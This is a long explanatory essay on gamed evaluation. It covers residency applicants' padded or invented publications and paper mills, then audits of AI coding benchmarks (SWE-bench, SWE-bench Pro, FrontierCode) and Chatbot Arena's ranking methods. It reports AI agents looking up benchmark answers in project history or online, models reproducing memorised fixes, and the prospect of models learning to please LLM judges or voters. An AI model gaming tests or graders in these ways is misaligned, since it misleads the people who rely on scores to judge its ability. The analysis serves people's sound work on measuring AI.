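Authentication can confirm that a listed paper exists and is the applicant's own work. Re-testing, like an audit test in schools, checks whether the applicant has the skills the paper is supposed to demonstrate.

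In 2024 medical schools verified, corrected or supplied 85.2% of the Step 2 scores in NRMP's data, and by 2026 the scores came directly from the exam's sponsors. Research entries have no equivalent check. NRMP says that it neither verifies nor evaluates them and that their quality "may vary greatly". In earlier reports it also guessed, without survey data, that some programmes may check the publications of applicants who interest them, but that most probably do not.

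Some applicants have misrepresented their publications. Sekas and Hutson (1995) checked 236 applications to a gastroenterology fellowship, a stage of training that follows residency. Fifty-three applicants claimed published articles, and 16 of them had misrepresented at least one, for example by citing an article that did not exist. That is 30% of those who claimed an article but only 7% of all applicants, so comparing rates across studies requires knowing their denominators. The study is also old and covers a single programme. Such checks can err in both directions, since a search may miss a genuine paper in an obscure journal, and finding a paper doesn't establish how much of it the applicant wrote.

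Better authentication would catch invented papers but not padding. Two applicants might each list 20 entries. The first invented 4 of them and got the other 16 from four solid studies, which she presented widely. The second has 20 genuine entries, nearly all of them posters and case reports that took a weekend each. A perfect check would cut the first list to 16 and leave the second at 20. The first applicant deserves to lose the post for lying, but the check doesn't measure the second applicant's ability. It may even encourage padding, because once programmes start to catch invented papers, slight but genuine ones become the safest way to lengthen a list.

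Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts, often fabricated, or places on an author list. The buyer gets an article in a real journal under their own name, so a director who checks only that the paper exists will accept it unless the journal has retracted it. In early 2020, Elisabeth Bik and other investigators of research fraud linked more than 400 papers to what appeared to be a single mill because the papers contained strikingly similar images. Most of the authors worked at Chinese hospitals. In 2023, the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles after finding widespread manipulation of peer review.

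### China's measures against counting papers

The Chinese cases had an obvious motive. Many hospitals required doctors to publish before they could be promoted, even doctors with little time or training for research, and many universities paid cash bonuses for papers in internationally indexed journals. In February 2020 the science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying the bonuses and using paper counts as the main basis for hiring and promotion. Assessors were to judge a few representative works instead.

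These measures targeted the reward for publishing, whereas authentication targets individual false papers. Removing the reward is in principle the stronger remedy, because a doctor who gains nothing from a slight paper has no reason to write or buy one. American residency selection moved in the opposite direction when it lost the Step 1 score, because that removed one of the main alternatives to the publication count.

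The effect of the measures is uncertain. Most of the articles that Hindawi retracted in 2023 had a co-author in China, and many of them appeared after the measures. The measures may still have reduced the number of such articles. But a ministry can change the official criteria more easily than it can change how promotion committees assess candidates. A committee with one afternoon to assess forty candidates may not have time to read their representative works, and it will then probably fall back on counting something.

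### Caps, selected works and direct tests

A cap on entries is the easiest reform, and the American application system has tried one on experiences but not on publications. Starting with the season that led to the 2024 Match, the main application form limited each applicant to ten experiences, counting research, paid work and volunteering together. The sum of NRMP's means for matched applicants in those three categories fell from 16.0 in 2022 to 10.1 in 2024, just above the limit. Abstracts, presentations and publications had no cap, and their mean rose from 7.9 to 10.0 over the same period.

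The cap makes one piece of evidence about Step 1 harder to interpret. The conference abstract *Changes in Research Productivity Metrics Among Residency Applicants Before and After USMLE* compared applicants to 23 specialties in 2020–2022 with those of 2025. The later applicants listed more research products but an average of 1.69 fewer research experiences. The cap would have lowered the number of listed experiences even if nobody had changed what they did, so the drop is weak evidence that students now produce more papers from fewer projects. Matched dermatology applicants averaged 14.0 research experiences in 2026, up from 6.4 two years earlier. By then, NRMP's definition no longer referred to what applicants had entered on the application form. Some of the increase must come from the new wording, which suggests that the cap changed what people listed more than what they did.

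A cap on how many publications applicants can list would end the race for the longest list and make applicants choose their best work. It would also remove most of the information in the count, since nearly everyone applying in neurosurgery would reach a limit of, say, five. Someone would then have to judge those five publications, so a cap makes most sense when the programme also asks for a few selected works and promises to read them.

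If 500 people apply and each sends three papers, reading them all at ten minutes a paper takes 250 hours. Reading the work of a shortlist of 50 takes 25 hours, which a department could manage, but it has to draw up the shortlist first, and the obvious quick way to do that is by exam scores and publication counts. Asking for selected works can therefore improve the final choice while leaving much of the pressure to publish. To weaken that pressure, the programme would also have to keep publication counts out of the shortlisting, for example by hiding them from the people who do it.

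Interviewers can check whether an applicant did the work behind a listed paper by asking why the study used a particular comparison group, or what result would have changed the conclusion. Someone who bought a place on the author list will struggle with questions that someone who did the work can usually answer. But ordinary interviews have a poor record. Kenny, McInnes and Singh (2013) pooled 80 studies of how residency selection methods relate to doctors' later performance and found little or no association for interviews or reference letters. Exam scores did best, but mainly at predicting other exam scores. A structured interview, which puts the same questions to everyone and scores the answers against criteria fixed in advance, should help because it leaves less room for personal liking. Applicants can still rehearse for one, especially if the questions stay the same each year.

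Observed practical tests come closest to measuring the skill that most programmes want. A candidate might stitch a wound in a model or take a history from an actor playing a patient. Preparation also undermines these tests less, because practising stitches makes someone better at stitching, whereas writing a tenth case report teaches little new. They still require trained examiners, equipment and a day of everyone's time, and candidates can learn the examiners' checklist. The United States had a national test of this kind, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which students examined actors. Its sponsors suspended it during the pandemic and abandoned it in 2021. It reported only a pass or a fail, so it could not have helped a programme choose between candidates who had passed.

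## SWE-bench: three versions of a coding benchmark

Practical tests can be much cheaper for programmers than for doctors, because a computer can run the finished code and check what it does. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests AI models this way on real software bugs. It became a standard measure of AI coding ability. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, helped repair it in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. It then recommended a successor, but retracted the recommendation later that year.

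### How a task is built and graded

Open-source developers work in public, mostly on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a fault describes it in a post called an issue. A developer then proposes a change to the code in a pull request, which usually includes tests, short programs that run the code and check the result. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change into the software.

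SWE-bench draws its tasks from this history. Each task pairs a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects with the code as it stood before the fix. The model gets the text of the issue and the old code, which it has to edit without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the edit, which catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The original version of SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks.

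The tests are a proxy for whether the model fixed the fault. They can reject a correct fix, which lowers the score, or accept an incomplete one, which raises it. The developers who wrote the tests had little reason to worry about either error, because they were checking one particular change and could also read it.

### The human-reviewed version

By August 2024 the best agents, meaning models that can run commands and edit files on their own, were solving 20% of the tasks. OpenAI suspected that many of the rest were impossible. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a function that ignored one of its settings. To pass, a solution had to display a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model could not read.

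OpenAI and the benchmark's creators recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% were excluded altogether. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the time-consuming tasks as it could.

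OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. Dropping hard tasks would also have raised the score, so OpenAI compared scores on the two versions among tasks that reviewers expected to take a developer about the same time. Scores rose within these groups too, which is consistent with the review having removed impossible tasks and not just difficult ones.

Both rated questions were about flaws that make scores too low. A reviewer who thought a test was too easy to pass could say so only in a free-text field for other problems. The review therefore gave good evidence that correct solutions would pass, but much weaker evidence that incorrect ones would fail. OpenAI also warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some tasks in training, because all the tasks came from public code.

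### OpenAI's audit of the Verified set

Progress later slowed, and the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer had flagged. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

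In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that were irrelevant to whether the fix worked. One task was to fix a tool that draws diagrams of a program but was ignoring some of the information in the code. The tests imported a helper function by the name the original developer had given it, `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. A model that fixed the tool with a function of any other name failed at the import, before the tests checked any diagrams.

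In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide, checking behaviour the description had not asked for. For example, a developer working on SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three faults in one function with a single change. The task described only one of them, a missing solution to certain equations, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 problems had other flaws.

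Eighty-two problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If all of those were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, less than three points below that rough ceiling.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked these problems for being hard, and hard problems are more likely to include impossible ones. The other 362 probably include few impossible problems, since o3 kept passing them, but they could easily have tests that are too lenient. A test that accepts almost anything makes a problem look easy, so an audit of hard problems will tend to miss it.

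### What the models had memorised

OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, based on an issue in the Django software, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting was added in about Django 4.1 or 4.2, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model had apparently learned about later changes to Django in training.

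To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each problem's description, tests and reference solution (the original human fix). It had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized, and could adapt its questions to the answers or supply the first words of a reply. A judging model rated how much each reply revealed. In the worst cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and staff read the examples before publishing them.

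All three models reproduced details of some tasks, and the clearest published example is Gemini's. Given only the ID of a task about usernames in Django, Gemini wrote out the bug and the complete fix, including the line numbers, which strongly suggests that both were in its training data.

GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition from the reference solution, which also checks for a missing password, although the fragment didn't mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the condition a few lines earlier than the original developer did, before the code finishes looking for a username.

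Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix for that task was to delete those lines, so they were part of the old code, which any model attempting the task can read. The example shows that Claude had memorised part of the library, but it is weaker evidence that it had memorised the solution.

This kind of probing can show that a model remembers a task, but not how much that memory raises its score. GPT-5 had the answers and was trying hard to extract them from the models it probed, and a model may recall less when it is just fixing a bug. OpenAI reported evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but did not estimate the effect on their scores.

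The flawed tests increase the effect of contamination on scores. A programmer who has never seen the name `get_annotation` can only guess it, but a model that remembers the original fix will pass. Once models can solve most of the problems with sound tests, remembering fixes is one of the few ways left to raise their scores. OpenAI concluded that improvements on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting its own scores and urged other developers to do the same.

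Scores then rose past the supposed ceiling. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%. In a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, one reader who had been using the benchmark to estimate how long a task models could handle wrote that it had seemed clear that scores would level off well below 100%. By September, Claude Opus 5 was at 97%, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI. That is 485 of the 500 problems, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible.

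There are several possible reasons, and the score alone is not enough to tell which apply. Some of the 82 may have been merely difficult, and a better model may be better at guessing what a project's developers would have called a function. The model may also have memorised fixes, although Anthropic had Claude estimate whether Mythos Preview had memorised each one and concluded that this did not explain the improvement. Agents can also look up the answer during a test, and NIST found some doing so in the project's stored history. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

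### SWE-bench Pro and a second audit

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes attempts to fix both problems. Scale Labs had people rewrite vague issues and add a list of requirements, rather than discard the issues. To limit contamination, it chose public projects whose licences require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code too, which it expected AI companies to avoid. The licence is only a deterrent, since the code is still on the web. The tasks are also bigger, with an average reference solution that changes 107 lines, compared with about 17 in one sample from Verified.

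SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out for later use, and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The private scores could be lower because the models had memorised public code or because the private tasks are harder. When OpenAI tested models for memorised Pro tasks, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

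The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of these tasks too. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents explored the code, ran the tests and examined why models had failed, repeating this several times for each task. A researcher then made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task, forming their own view before looking at the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

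The engineers and the agents also disagreed about what was wrong. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in the same task. They differed most on tests with low coverage, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents in about 30 (4.1%). OpenAI regarded the agents' count as conservative. The engineers' count could be too high, since they saw only tasks that a filter had already marked as suspicious. But neither group covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both counts could be too low for the benchmark as a whole.

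OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. It now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It considers issues and pull requests a poor source for benchmarks because the people involved worked out the details in long conversations, and the description, code and tests don't always match.

### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

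A model could score above 70% even though 30% of the tasks are "broken", because some of those tasks are too easy to pass and some of the others may be possible.

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means that the model passed 587. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, so even if the model passed all 482 sound ones, it must also have passed 105 broken ones. Low coverage accounts for some of these, and the engineers saw it as the main problem in 69 of the broken tasks. The main flaw in the other 180, such as overly strict tests or missing requirements, should make them harder. If all 180 had been impossible, the highest score would have been 551 out of 731, or 75.4%. The model therefore passed at least 36 of them, whether by inference, luck, memory or looking up the answer. The agents' lower count gives a ceiling of 76.7% and at least 26 such tasks.

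These are minimums. In practice the model will have failed some sound tasks too, and for each of those it must have passed one more broken task.

Flaws in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Suppose a model can solve 70 tasks in 100. If the tests wrongly reject 10 of its good solutions and wrongly accept 10 of its bad ones, it still scores 70, even though a fifth of the results are wrong. These errors can also distort comparisons between models, because strict tests do less harm to a model that has memorised the original code, and lenient tests help a model that does the minimum. Readers can't tell from the share of flawed tasks alone whether scores are too high or too low, or which models gain.

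### Whether maintainers would accept the changes

Even perfect tests would measure only whether the code works, while a maintainer also cares whether other people can read it and build on it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has twice added human review as a further check.

The first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as written. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a typical task. The sample of four is very small, and the reviewers did not maintain either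 project. They also had to discard several attempts in which the agent had found the human fix on GitHub.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in Verified. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change, though they could sometimes have guessed. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

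METR used this result to adjust for strictness and disagreement among reviewers. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, half the human rate, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below those from the automated tests, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap also appeared to widen over time, but not when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their day.

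What the gap means depends on why the maintainers rejected the changes. Some changes broke other code or didn't fix the bug, so the tests were too lenient and the score was too high even as a measure of bug fixing. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Passing these was correct if the benchmark is meant to measure bug fixing, and the score misleads only readers who take it as the share of a maintainer's work that a model could do.

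METR also checked whether the tests had rejected acceptable changes. In a side check of 27 issues where a model's change had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted only one of the changes. This is compatible with OpenAI's count of 82 flawed problems, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether it had rejected an acceptable one. A model may fail an unfair test with a solution that was bad anyway. METR did not choose the 27 issues at random, so they can't establish how much the strict tests lowered models' scores, but they suggest that the effect was smaller than the number of flawed tests implies.

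The study gave each model a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after comments. METR thought better instructions might well solve many of the quality problems. But the review was lenient in one respect, because maintainers ignored missing tests. All five models are now more than a year old.

### FrontierCode

A panel of maintainers can't review every new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into a benchmark that runs automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

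For every task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks as blockers those that a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. A model's overall score can therefore differ from the percentage of its changes that are fit to merge. For example, a model that cleared the blockers on 60 out of 100 tasks and met three-quarters of the weighted criteria on those would score 45%.

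Several of the grading methods address flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. When a test depends on an arbitrary name, a language model can adapt the test to the name the agent chose. This would have allowed many rejected solutions to the `get_annotation` task to pass. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail if they detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model also reviews style and readability against the maintainer's written criteria.

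One published task asks for a new function that prints warnings, and for its use everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because the message would be split up if someone later changed where warnings go. The instructions never said how to print a long warning, but a careful programmer might well foresee the trouble with printing one warning in two ways. That makes this requirement different from the narrow tests that OpenAI complained about, where nobody could have deduced the name `get_annotation`. People will disagree about which requirements a competent developer could work out, and a maintainer's personal taste can lead to some that a developer couldn't.

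Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions didn't mention. The table gives Cognition's launch scores, with each model at its best setting.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
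| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

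The top two models lost about 10 points between versions, and the others lost between 19 and 27. This could be because some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark, or because harder tasks hurt weaker models more. The tasks and the criteria changed together, so the table isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### What human judgement costs and how it could be gamed

Human review caught faults in both directions that automated tests had missed, but it took a lot of time. The first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of developers' time, or about three years of full-time work for one person. The review behind Verified needed more than 5,000 separate assessments and still missed the 82 flawed problems that OpenAI found later. Reviewers also disagree. Maintainers turned down a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted, so one reviewer's verdict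 on one change is weak evidence.

Criteria written in advance can be reused for every model that takes the test, but they also create a fixed target. Lu and colleagues had each task's author act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then had Devin look for further tricks. They also asked for a valid solution unlike the original, to find criteria that were too strict. They report 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but the same article also gives 81% as the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with Pro, so it isn't clear what the number covers. Outside groups can't easily check it because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in what counts as good code.

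Secrecy also can't stop a developer from training models to score well with a similar grader. If a language model judges readability, a model could learn which comments and layout earn high marks without getting better at design. Human reviewers may be swayed in the same way, since tidy code with confident documentation is pleasant to read and takes effort to doubt. A separate safeguard applies to agents that go online during the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that a run gets zero if Cognition flags it for unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a page that contains the solution.

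METR points out that maintainers' standards may also shift as AI agents write and review more of the code. If maintainers get used to verbose changes and start accepting them, models will score better on a new round of reviews without having improved.

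## Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many private entries

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. It gets human judgement free, whereas Cognition needed thousands of hours of developers' time to build that judgement into its benchmark. Researchers at several universities, working as LMSYS, launched the site in May 2023, and a company called Arena (formerly LMArena) now runs it. Visitors ask whatever they like, so there is no fixed set of answers to memorise. But a developer can enter many versions of a model in private and publish only the best, or tune a model to voters' tastes.

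### From votes to ratings

As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a question and gets two answers side by side, from models labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it.

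A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, because some models face weaker opponents than others. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their games. Every model has a rating, and its chance of winning depends on the difference between its rating and its opponent's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

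If A has a rating of 1300 and B has 1200, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 30 points gives 54%. The site chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. This lets it compare two models that have never been paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Any rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard error at about 347/√n points for a model with n votes against equally good opponents. That is 15 points after about 540 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

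### Private entries and unequal data

Singh and colleagues audited the leaderboard using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The published records leave out private entries, so the team looked for them with a program that visited the site between January and March 2025, collected 5,864 pairings and asked the models who had made them. (Arena discards votes on conversations that reveal a model's identity, so these visits should not have affected the ratings.) The answers attributed 27 unnamed models to Meta and ten to Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are approximate, since a model's answer can be wrong, and the team could not identify the makers of 14 others. The visits also took place shortly before Meta released its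 Llama 4 family, so the comparison may exaggerate how unusual Meta was. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every question visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper's low figure, 8.9% in the current text, covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

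Some of the inequality came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in about a third of the pairings that Singh and colleagues collected. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

Old questions are useful to a developer because visitors repeat them. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

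### The experiment behind the 112% figure

The 112% gain reported in the paper comes from an experiment on training with Arena data and does not measure the benefit of entering many private variants.

Singh and colleagues trained three otherwise identical copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training material. Each copy answered the 500 questions in ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's researchers had compiled from visitors' harder questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena conversations won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the first.

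Arena objected that the experiment could not show a gain on the leaderboard because no people had voted in it. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question.

It is also unclear how much of the gain was inflation. The copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so the Arena data did not help there. But MMLU is a weak audit test here, because a model could get much better at answering people's questions without learning more facts. Votes from a different group of users would have been more informative.

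### How much luck the best of 27 contains

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1300, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will have a measured rating of about 1330. The extra 30 points come from the regressional mechanism, selection for good luck, applied to the developer's own entries. The table gives the average excess for other numbers of variants.

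| Equally good variants entered | Excess after about 540 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 23 | 10 |
| 27 | 30 | 13 |
| 50 | 34 | 14 |

The first few entries make the most difference. Singh and colleagues use a simpler approximation, noise × √(2 ln N) for N variants, which gives too high a value when N is this small. For the 27 variants, it would give more than 38 points.

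The researchers also tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who can publish the higher rating and discard the lower one still benefits from that noise.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the top-rated one is real. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants also vary around 1300, with a standard deviation of 20. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25, and the highest is about 1350. On average, 20²/25², or 64%, of that 50-point lead is real, so the chosen variant is about 32 points better than the average variant and the other 18 points are luck.

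Collecting more votes removes the part of the chosen variant's lead that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from a real difference between variants. Singh and colleagues' formula treats the whole lead as bias. That is a reasonable measure of the advantage over a rival who can enter only once, but it overstates the error in the rating, because the chosen variant really does win more votes than the others would.

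The size of the advantage depends on how much the variants differ, which outsiders don't know. The paper originally put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, but Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. The revised simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena's estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table for equally good variants. The dispute was therefore mainly over how much real variants differ and whether a developer who picks the better one is gaming the leaderboard, with little disagreement about how much luck adds.

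### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, an "experimental" version ranked second on the leaderboard. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a commentary from the time, gives its rating as 1417 and raised the possibility that Meta had optimised for the Arena. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, but Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation and released a different version.

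The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's contests and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, though the differences in rating were often marginal, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places the released model 15th of 101 at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks. Both ranks are well below second place, though they aren't directly comparable because the two lists cover different models.

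Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The experimental version may really have been better at winning votes, so the whole fall can't be attributed to lucky selection among the 27 private entries. More votes would have made its rating more precise, but the rating would still have been for a model that Meta's users could not download.

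### Length and formatting

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS had already studied how an answer's style affects votes. Its researchers added four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation: length, and the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. This method, called style control, estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and removes that effect from each model's rating.

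For length, it uses

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. After the features were rescaled to be comparable, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no other feature's coefficient exceeded 0.031. If two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, one unit of rescaled length difference raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

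With style control, the small model Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These corrected ratings can be wrong too. LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. Correcting for length could penalise a model for being thorough. The four features also don't include flattery or a confident tone, so a developer could use those to win votes instead. A model trained against a learned judge of what voters like could pick up such habits without anyone identifying them.

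A style correction that works for one kind of question may also fail on another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects when models searched the web. It went back to showing uncorrected ratings by default on its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

### Arena's reply and the rules in 2026

Arena denied having an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Its published rules, which Willison (2024) quoted a year before the paper, allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena promised that a future version would explicitly allow developers to test several variants at once, which suggests that the old rules were unclear about this. It said that any developer could have done the same, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. Singh and colleagues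 found no private entries from academic laboratories, and took this as a sign that only some developers knew about the option.

In its reply, Arena offered to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The rule it introduced in September 2025 is broader and covers any model that a developer tests anonymously and then releases. The model's rating is "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes, though the rule includes no specific number.

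Arena's rules as of autumn 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several private variants, see the results privately and withdraw an entry. Arena also still gives them the conversations. However, once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop, and it will publish the rating. A developer who wants a rating at launch, before the normal public release, must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

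Arena now also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A model that left early keeps a rating based on an older mix of questions, and that mix changes over time. Russian questions, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

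Some of Arena's newer corrections work like style control. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into blind contests. The left-hand answer had an advantage in those votes, and so did models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added both effects to its score calculation.

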